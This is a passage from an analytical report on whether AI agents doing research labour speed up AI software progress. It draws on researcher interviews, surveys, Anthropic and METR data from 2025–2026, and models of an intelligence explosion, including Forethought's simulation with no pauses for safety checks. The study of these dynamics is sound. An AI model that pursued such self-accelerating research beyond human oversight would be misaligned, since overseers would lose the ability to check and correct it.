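| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 | 4.4–6.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 | 10–21 |

A 900-fold increase is almost ten doublings. If every doubling has the same proportional effect, these answers imply that doubling labour speeds up software progress by 8 to 47 percent. If compute sets a ceiling, the first doubling has a larger effect than this average and the last has a smaller one. Ho and Whitfill's weights give 10 to 26 percent per doubling, depending on λ, so the interviews don't narrow the range.

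The researchers also disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time. Researcher 4 expected it to shrink, as it would in the Jones equation after a one-off increase in labour. Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow. They may have assumed that the copies would keep getting smarter, which the interview script left open.

### Getting more from each experiment

Most of the five researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queued for chips, so more thinking would not help enormously. Another could list many things to improve, such as network designs, training data and optimisers, but said testing them would still take compute.

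The interviewers then asked how much the copies could gain by using the same compute better. The table gives the answers as speed-ups, most of which apply to the experimental part of a project.

| Change | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 | Researcher 4 | Researcher 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experiment has bugs | 1.3 | 1.5–2 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1.05 |
| Better-designed experiments | 1.15 | less than for bugs | 2–4 | 2–5 | 1.1–1.15 |
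| Smaller experiments where possible | 1.05 | more than for bugs | 10 | very large | 1.15–1.2 |
| Better sharing of chips and staff | 1.2 | about the same as for bugs | 10–100 | little | 1.05 |

Some of the disagreement comes from different views of current practice. One researcher thought competent people already choose experiments almost as well as possible. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that better judgement could pick more of them. Fixing bugs would help small experiments most, because companies usually find bugs at small scale before starting a large run. Small experiments can also mislead. For example, training on human ratings of a model's answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

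The answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Researcher 3's lowest figures for the four gains multiply to 400, yet this researcher expected overall progress to be 20 times as fast. Part of the gap is expected, because the gains overlap and some apply only to experiments, but it still suggests that people answer each question separately instead of using one consistent account of how research proceeds.

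A larger set of interviews put less emphasis on compute. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. One company researcher called human time "a very key constraint on progress" at present. In an older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), respondents considered the reverse question of how unlimited compute would affect the pace of AI research. Only 51.2 percent thought the pace would at least double, so nearly half must have thought that something other than compute was holding research back.

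### Forecasting an acceleration

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities instead of speed-ups. Their pilot study surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The main question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median probability for this threefold acceleration was 20 percent, and the superforecasters' was 8 percent.

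This forecast depends on more than the effect of extra labour. Effective compute includes hardware, so a boom in chip production could also cause the acceleration, although both groups thought that unlikely. If hardware grows fourfold and software threefold in a normal year, software progress would have to become 5.5 times as fast to cause the acceleration alone. The forecast also depends on when AI systems will be able to do research. An expert who says 20 percent may think that capable AI researchers have a 25 percent chance of arriving in time and would very probably cause the acceleration, or that they will almost certainly arrive in time but would probably not be enough to cause it.

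Some of the conditional questions help separate these two views. If tests showed that AI systems do better than people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18 percent, but the experts' would hardly change, at 20.5 percent. The experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Most of the answers in Forethought's interviews, which assumed full automation from the start, also imply a speed-up of at least threefold.

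### Slow corporations

People know more about companies with too few good researchers than about companies with 900 times the usual labour. To draw on this knowledge, Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies that each have a total of 10 million chip-years of compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
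| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | today's median at a leading company | today's mix after rapid hiring | the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Because total compute is the same, having a week instead of a year amounts to thinking about 50 times more slowly. The reader first guesses how much less SlowCorp would achieve than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. They then argue that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold. Their best guess is 20-fold.

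The second step adds far more people, but Greenblatt and Lifland assume that larger workforces duplicate more work. After this adjustment, the extra staff count as roughly a threefold increase in labour at each step. Combined with the 50-fold difference in time, this means each step amounts to about 160 times the labour, before counting quality. Greenblatt elsewhere gives labour a weight of 0.6, which would turn this into a 21-fold speed-up. The guess of 20 is therefore consistent with his other estimate but isn't independent evidence for it.

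Losing labour may slow progress more than gaining labour speeds it up. Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this objection with a wheat farm, where having a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but having a hundred times as much would add little. In the production function from the dispute over substitution, with equal weights, λ = 1 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.71, dividing labour by 160 makes progress almost 40 times slower, while multiplying it by 160 makes progress only about four times faster. Someone who accepts this function can agree that SlowCorp would make very little progress and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

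Greenblatt and Lifland reply that there is no particular reason to think the benefits of labour run out at the level of today's researchers. Greenblatt made the same reply to Davidson, who answered that companies already spend heavily on both researchers and chips, and that answer applies here too.

A commenter on the forum copy of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised a related difficulty. Today's methods were not designed for SlowCorp's ratio of 625,000 chips per researcher. In a world that had always been short of researchers, people would have automated more of their experiments and learned to finish large training runs in a day. So part of SlowCorp's imagined failure comes from not having adapted, and that part is not evidence of how much more labour would help. The right comparison is with a SlowCorp that had adapted, but the commenter had no intuition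 about how well it would do.

Other asymmetries are smaller. A week, unlike a year, may be too short to start a project. Losing the best people may also hurt more than raising everyone else to their level helps. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss both but don't think they undermine the comparison.

### How much weight the answers deserve

Forethought recruited its five interviewees through its authors' professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. METR warns that some of its summary figures are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. Field and colleagues had more participants, but only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to talk.

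None of these people has seen anything like the change they were asked about. A 900-fold increase in staff would take eight years at the rate OpenAI grew between 2022 and 2025. People may also misjudge their own experience. METR (2026) gives tentative reasons to think that technical workers overstate how much AI already helps them. Researchers who wait for chips every day also notice the shortage of compute, but they have no similar reminder of the ideas that nobody had time to think of.

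Many respondents also have an interest in the answer. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed said that AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they depend on investors, and that strong believers in rapid progress are more likely to join them. Academics have the opposite incentive. One participant said that talking about an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". It's hard to say which way these incentives bias estimates of the value of labour. A company might want investors to believe in automated researchers, which would favour high estimates, but it might also want their money for chips, which would favour low ones.

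### Half the researchers

Questions about smaller changes require less extrapolation. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received 738 responses from recent authors at two large machine-learning conferences, who each answered a random subset of the questions. Some estimated how much less AI capabilities would have progressed if only half as many researchers of the same quality had worked on AI over the past decade. The median answer was 25 percent less, compared with 60 percent less if the cost of hardware had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold.

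By the end of the period, hardware is cut by a factor of four in one question, while labour is cut by only a factor of two in the other. This difference may be part of why compute appears to matter far more than labour in these answers.

The answer about researchers is also surprisingly high. If software efficiency triples every year, it doubles about 16 times in a decade. In the Jones equation, permanently halving the number of researchers eventually reduces progress by a number of doublings equal to the labour-only returns. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 0.32, the loss is 2 percent of the decade's software progress, and with a value of 1 it is 6 percent. A loss of 25 percent would require labour-only returns of about 4. The respondents more likely imagined that half as many researchers would make progress at three quarters of the pace every year, and didn't consider that a slower field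 would have easier discoveries left to make.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023 and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Cheaper computing again had the largest estimated effect, and researcher effort had one of the smallest. So many people answered 0 or 100 percent that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

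### Twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both

Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both. If the managers answer in terms of the immediate pace of software progress, each answer gives an elasticity, which is the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up. Here is an example with invented answers.

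| Change | Pace of progress | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the researchers | 1.2 times | 0.26 |
| Twice the compute | 1.4 times | 0.49 |
| Twice both | 1.7 times | 0.77 |

Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so the last elasticity, 0.77, is λ. Dividing the first elasticity, 0.26, by λ gives labour's weight, about a third. With this weight and OpenAI's growth rates, the steady-growth shortcut gives an r of 0.96 and labour-only returns of about 0.33. Dividing λ by r then gives a β of 0.8. The survey would therefore make it possible to separate λ from β, which two historical growth rates can't do.

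The third question also checks whether the weighted product fits. In the example, the first two speed-ups multiply to 1.68, close to the 1.7 expected from doubling both inputs. If managers instead expected 1.2 times the pace from doubling either input and twice the pace from doubling both, the elasticity of substitution would be only about 0.2. Elasticities closer to 1 would be as hard to detect as in a randomised experiment. Rounding also makes labour's weight less certain. If the true answer to the first question is between 1.15 and 1.25, the weight could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.42.

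We can do a rough version of this calculation with the 2022 survey. The median respondent expected 35 percent less progress with half the funding, which would pay for roughly half the researchers and half the compute. If we treat the answers as changes in pace, the elasticities are 0.41 for researchers and 0.62 for funding, so labour's weight is about two thirds. This is twice Ho and Whitfill's figure and would raise OpenAI's labour-only returns from 0.32 to 0.74. But many respondents were probably academics, who spend less on compute than AI companies do, and funding also pays for other things, such as data.

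Managers might repeat the proportions of their budgets, in which case the survey would add nothing to the cost-share method. The survey would be most useful where that method fails, as when a manager can't buy more chips at the market price but can still say what they would be worth. The company could also record managers' predictions before it gives a team more people or chips, and later compare them with what the team achieved.

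## AI labour inside the companies, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, researchers at several AI companies have worked with AI agents, programs that can write code, run it and fix their own mistakes for hours with little help. Agents that do work people would otherwise do add to research labour, much as a sudden, large increase in staff would. If labour matters much, software progress should therefore have sped up. Testing this requires estimates of how much labour the agents added and how much the pace of progress changed, both of which are hard to measure.

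### What the agents do

Anthropic has published the most detail about its own agents. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code accepted into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025. Accepted code per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose eightfold by the second quarter of 2026.

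Agents also need less supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The direct effect could be modest. If the share refers to working time, handing over 26 percent of the work lets people do about 35 percent more of the rest. Any larger gain has to come from AI speeding up the other three quarters, or from agents doing work that people would not otherwise have done.

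OpenAI stated that internal coding models' share of its research compute grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1 percent, since it can't exceed 100 percent. Such fast growth still matters for research effort, because the cost-share rule weights each input's growth by its share of spending. Suppose AI labour made up 5 percent of research spending while it grew at this rate, and all other inputs tripled every year. Research effort would then grow almost fivefold a year instead of threefold, and software progress would have to be about 40 percent faster for r to stay the same.

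The agents are already very good at well-defined problems. Anthropic regularly gives its models a program that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In another project, Anthropic asked whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. A team of agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

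Favaro and Clark also tested the models' judgement. They found 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's answer 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Because the researcher had chosen badly in every example, this doesn't show that the models have better judgement overall. Agents also still get stuck. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

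### Trials and surveys

The best-designed study of AI assistance is also the most out of date. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, according to the study's abstract, which is reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by about half.

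METR ran a later study with newer tools, but it was less successful. METR (2026) says lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably affected who took part and what they worked on. Developers who ran several agents at once also gave unreliable figures for the time each task took. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much more.

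Most other evidence is self-reported. In METR's survey of technical workers from May 2026, the median respondent thought that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. Gains in speed can overstate gains in output, since people can spend the time they save on less valuable things. On one question, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup, perhaps because they had the trial in mind.

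People at Anthropic report much larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The model's system card, a technical report released with it, also gives a figure of 4. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. By October, staff who used the company's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

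| Source | AI tools from | Method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial | Early 2025 | Random assignment of tasks | 0.84 times the speed |
| METR's survey | Early 2026 | Self-report | 1.4–2 times the value, 3 times the speed |
| Anthropic's poll | March 2026 | Self-report | 4 times the output |
| Anthropic's informal polls | October 2026 | Self-report | 12 times the productivity |

The October figure comes from quick polls on Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered them very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed as much as the developers in the trial did, the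 fourfold gain of March was really 2.7-fold.

### From faster work to faster research

Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, concluded from the increase that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, under standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

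Suppose a researcher spends half their time on code and half on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, and research output is a product of the two, weighted by their shares of time. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If coding takes only a third of the time, the factor is 2, and if it takes a quarter, about 1.7.

In the weighted product, extra code can partly replace other work. A reader of Kwa's note considered the case in which it can't. Even if code took no time, the researcher in the example could do only twice as much of everything else, and so would have a use for only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means either that code does replace some other work, or that much of the new code isn't worth much. The second explanation is plausible because code now takes so little effort to produce. One guess, in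 a Redwood Research post, is that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, since people would generate a lot of very low-value code.

Time saved is misleading for a similar reason. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one class of errors in Anthropic's service. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have given an engineer four years for it, so the fixes were presumably worth much less than four years of work. As a commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out, neither time saved nor the share of work done by AI accounts for how AI changes which work a company does. A better measure is how much faster the staff would have to work without AI to make the same progress.

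Progress depends on experiments and hardware as well as labour, so even a correct estimate of labour uplift does not measure how much faster progress becomes. The Mythos Preview system card claims that doubling the pace of overall progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one Anthropic observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author guesses that making staff 5 times as fast would be enough, and believes the figure would be around 8 under a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

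| Uplift needed to double the pace of progress | Implied elasticity | Pace of progress with a fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 40 times | 0.19 | 1.3 times |
| 8 times | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| 5 times | 0.43 | 1.8 times |

The same fourfold uplift could therefore mean 30 percent or 80 percent faster progress, depending on the weight of labour, which is again the point of disagreement. More accurate surveys of uplift wouldn't settle it.

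### How much must each model help with the next?

Cunningham and colleagues used the uplift figures to check whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without more people or chips. In the simple threshold model, this requires r × e > 1, where e is the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent. They split e into two factors that someone might be able to measure:

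r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log efficiency) > 1

ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled every year. For the last factor, they compared the scores of many models with the compute used to train them. Each doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points (6.5 points per unit of natural log). They assume that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute.

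The threshold for the middle factor is then 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort for each ECI point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to it made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive, progress would be at the threshold.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and the fourfold uplift from the system card at the end. Spread over 16 points, this is

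ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9 percent per point. At the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to multiply research effort by almost 12.

The feedback is therefore a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. If researchers raise efficiency by 1 percent, better AI systems add about 0.56 percent to research effort, which eventually raises efficiency by another 0.56 percent. The next round adds 0.32 percent, and so on until the gains run out. Together they add up to about 2.3 times the original improvement, which is already a substantial effect.

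The result depends heavily on the inputs, as the table shows. The last column is the product of the three factors, which has to exceed 1.

| Change in assumptions | Threshold per ECI point | Actual gain per ECI point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Uplift of 2 instead of 4 | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Labour has a weight of one third in research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| Research effort grows fourfold a year | 19% | 9% | 0.45 |
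| Uplift rose from 1.5 to 4 over the last 8 points | 15% | 12% | 0.80 |
| Software progress is tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| The same, with fewer ECI points per unit of efficiency | 11% | 9% | 0.76 |

The original estimate treats a fourfold uplift in engineers' work as a fourfold increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that effort usually increases by less, because labour is only one input. If labour is given Ho and Whitfill's weight of a third, the feedback is less than a fifth as strong as it would need to be. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the fourfold figure very likely too high.

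On the other hand, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase in the value of each point. Early coding agents helped little and later ones a lot, so the latest points were probably worth more than 9 percent each. But the reported jump from 4 to 12 times between March and October 2026 doesn't clearly show a further increase. If Anthropic's models were improving by about 29 points a year, as its own index suggests for the period after late 2025, they gained roughly 17 points in those seven months. Each point was then worth about 6 percent, even if the polls are accurate.

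Anson Ho's guess of tenfold yearly software progress would put the feedback above the threshold if each unit of efficiency were still worth 6.5 points, but that value would probably have to be lower. At 6.5 points per unit, fourfold growth in training compute and threefold software progress should add about 16 points a year, close to the 15.5 that Anthropic's models gained before late 2025. Tenfold software progress would raise the predicted gain to 24 points. To match the observed 15.5, each unit would have to be worth only about 4.2 points, which would bring the product back below 1.

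The number of ECI points per unit is uncertain for another reason. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the historical gain in efficiency depended on larger training runs, so if hardware were fixed, better algorithms might add fewer points than extra compute did in the past.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle factor without surveys. One more ECI point seems to be worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. Under the cost-share rule, multiplying that percentage by AI labour's share of research spending gives the extra point's effect on research effort. If the share is 5 percent, the point adds about 1 percent to research effort, far less than the 9 percent from the survey. AI labour would have to make up at least half of all research spending to reach the threshold.

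No company has published this share, so the size of the gap between the two methods is unknown. The cost-share rule is probably inaccurate here because it assumes that companies have had time to adjust their spending. OpenAI's use of coding models grew 100-fold in half a year, which suggests that the models had been worth far more than they cost. The 15 to 30 percent figure comes from older research on how larger training runs can replace extra computation when a model runs, and it may leave out the value of being able to do a task for the first time.

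### Has progress sped up?

If agents have added a lot of useful labour, new models should be improving faster than before. The most thorough check of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. They also saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

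METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR puts growth in this score since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to passages quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

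This was faster than many people expected. Zvi notes that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

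The estimate of 1.9 depends on the choice of data and method. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. The 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, published earlier, gave an estimate of 1.7, and unreleased models account for the increase to 1.9. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

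A trend based on a few models can also change a lot depending on where it starts. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses an analysis that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the faster trend begins with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. If it begins with Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points, or 4.28-fold. Mythos Preview accounted for most of this jump, and a single unusually large model could produce such a jump without any lasting change in the pace of research. Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the old trend line. METR's estimate is more convincing than Anthropic's because METR's data cover another half-year of models.

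### What else could explain it

Progress has sped up before without much help from agents. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, ten months before Claude Code came out. The likely causes are reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of capability, but it found no acceleration on a fourth. A new training method can therefore double the pace on benchmarks, so the timing of the latest acceleration isn't enough to show that labour caused it.

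Faster growth in computing power could also explain the acceleration. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, and more revenue pays for more chips. But METR, which had access to Anthropic's figures for training compute, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

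This finding leaves the role of experimental compute uncertain. Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, while OpenAI's compute spending grew 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025. If Anthropic's experimental compute also grew fivefold, Ho and Whitfill's weights imply that research effort after a year was about 20 percent higher than it would have been with 3.7-fold growth. That could explain part of the acceleration, but not a doubling. Some of the increased spending also paid for running Claude as a researcher, which counts as labour.

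METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors were important in late 2025. Its reasons for this split are hard to examine because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the report of about 100 pages that METR gave it. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, but says it's hard to tell exactly how much.

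AI assistance explains the timing of the faster trend better than autonomous research does. The trend begins in October 2025, when agents were doing almost nothing on their own, and new models reflect research from months before their release. People at Anthropic also told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI helping researchers. If agents working alone have a large effect, it should appear mainly in models that finish training after the summer of 2026.

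### What the acceleration implies about labour

Together, the input and output figures give a rough estimate of what doubling research labour would do. Suppose training compute grows fourfold and software efficiency threefold in a normal year. ECI scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so for them to rise twice as fast, effective compute must grow twice as fast on a log scale. If training compute grows no faster, software has to provide the whole increase, which makes software progress 3.3 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, it would by itself make software progress 2.8 times as fast.

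The table converts this into the effect of a single doubling, for different views of how much labour AI added.

| Overall pace | Software pace due to AI | Effect of doubling labour if AI quadrupled it | If AI raised it 12-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 24% faster | 13% faster |
| 2 times | 2.8 times | 68% faster | 33% faster |
| 3 times | 4.6 times | 115% faster | 53% faster |

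Ho and Whitfill's weights imply that doubling labour makes software progress 10 to 26 percent faster. METR's central estimate implies a larger effect, but the low end of its range fits Ho and Whitfill's figures. The column for a 12-fold increase probably understates the effect of labour, since staff reported that gain only in October and had much less help for most of the year.

A smaller uplift makes the figures harder to reconcile. If AI doubled research labour, as the higher answers in METR's survey might suggest, it could at most double the pace of software progress, which is less than the factor of 2.8, even if labour were the only input and no work were duplicated. Either Anthropic's researchers gained more than the technical workers in the survey, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or benchmark scores overstate the speedup in software progress. AI might also have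 made experiments more informative, as in TasteVal, which would act like extra compute.

The table shows the immediate effect on the pace of progress, not the long-run returns. In the Jones equation, part of the speed-up from a one-off increase in labour should fade after about a year. This fading would not be visible yet, because AI labour was still growing quickly throughout 2026. Detecting it would require data from a company that used the same AI models for research for at least a year while its staff and compute grew as usual.

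## What the estimates imply for an intelligence explosion

If the returns to research (r) are above 1, fully automated research should accelerate. How fast and for how long depends on the pace of progress at the moment of automation, the separate exponents λ and β, and how much room for improvement is left. With different but defensible values, the same historical record implies either a tenfold acceleration within a year and a half or a slowdown.

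### From exponents to months

Chan and colleagues give the simplest worked example. They start from the average exponents in Ho and Whitfill's estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume that AI systems do all the research, that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, and that neither compute nor data limits them. The growth rate of efficiency, A, is then proportional to A^(λ − β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31 percent, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last.

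For the pace to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double log2(10)/0.39 = 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, and add up the series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) = 17 months

By then, what now takes a year would take about five weeks. But most of the acceleration comes late. Nine doublings would take 41 months at today's pace, so progress over the whole 17 months averages only 2.4 times that pace. The equation then implies infinitely many more doublings in less than two further months, so it must break down soon after the point where Chan and colleagues stop.

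In their example, labour accounts for all the progress, whereas Ho and Whitfill attribute only a third of it to labour. If compute stays fixed and labour has a weight of s in research effort, each doubling takes 2^(β − λs) times as long as the last. When s is one third, each doubling takes 1.46 times as long, so progress slows down.

The result also depends on λ. The estimate of 1.40 is probably too high, since it mostly reflects the prior in Ho and Whitfill's method. The table shows the same calculation with Stockfish's λ of 0.39, keeping r at 1.39 before any adjustment for labour's weight.

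| λ | Labour's weight | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace after nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times today's |
| 0.39 | 1 | 93% | 31 months | 2 times today's |
| 0.39 | 1/3 | 111% | 64 months | 0.4 times today's |
| 1.40 | 1/3 | 146% | 282 months | 0.03 times today's |

In the second row, progress still accelerates, but the pace takes 56 months to rise tenfold. Efficiency would have to improve about two-billion-fold first, and it may reach a physical limit before that.

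None of these rows includes the jump in research labour when AI systems take over from people. If that jump made progress eight times as fast at the start, the first doubling would take 17 days. Even in the last row, the next five doublings would be faster than today's, and all six would take about 10.5 months instead of 27. A loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore produce more than two years' worth of software progress in under a year.

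### Forethought's simulation

The initial jump matters a lot in the best-known simulation, which Davidson and Houlden published at Forethought in 2025. It begins with the same 900-fold increase in research labour as Forethought's interviews, but compute stays constant, and no one pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice. The simulation then repeatedly draws four inputs at random.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
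|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Labour-only returns to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Increase in pace from doubling labour, in doublings | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden compared several estimates of the initial speed-up. The five interviewees' answers imply a factor of 10 when they were asked about the total, and 28 when they were asked about each source of speed separately. Interviews by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, suggest 21. A simple calculation with equal weights on labour and compute gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

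The room for improvement is the most speculative input. A person's lifetime of learning takes the brain roughly 10^24 operations, and Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to automate research takes about 10^28. Matching the brain would therefore require a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, give or take a factor of 100. They guess that software could then become 10,000 to 10 billion times as efficient as the brain, because the brain learns from little data, much of it irrelevant to any one job. As software approaches its limit, r falls towards zero.

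The simulation gives these chances of compressing several years of progress into a short period:

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the first column to 60 and 20 percent. "Progress" includes the usual contribution of growing compute, which they put at half the total. Without that contribution, it takes six years' worth of software progress to equal three years' worth of total AI progress.

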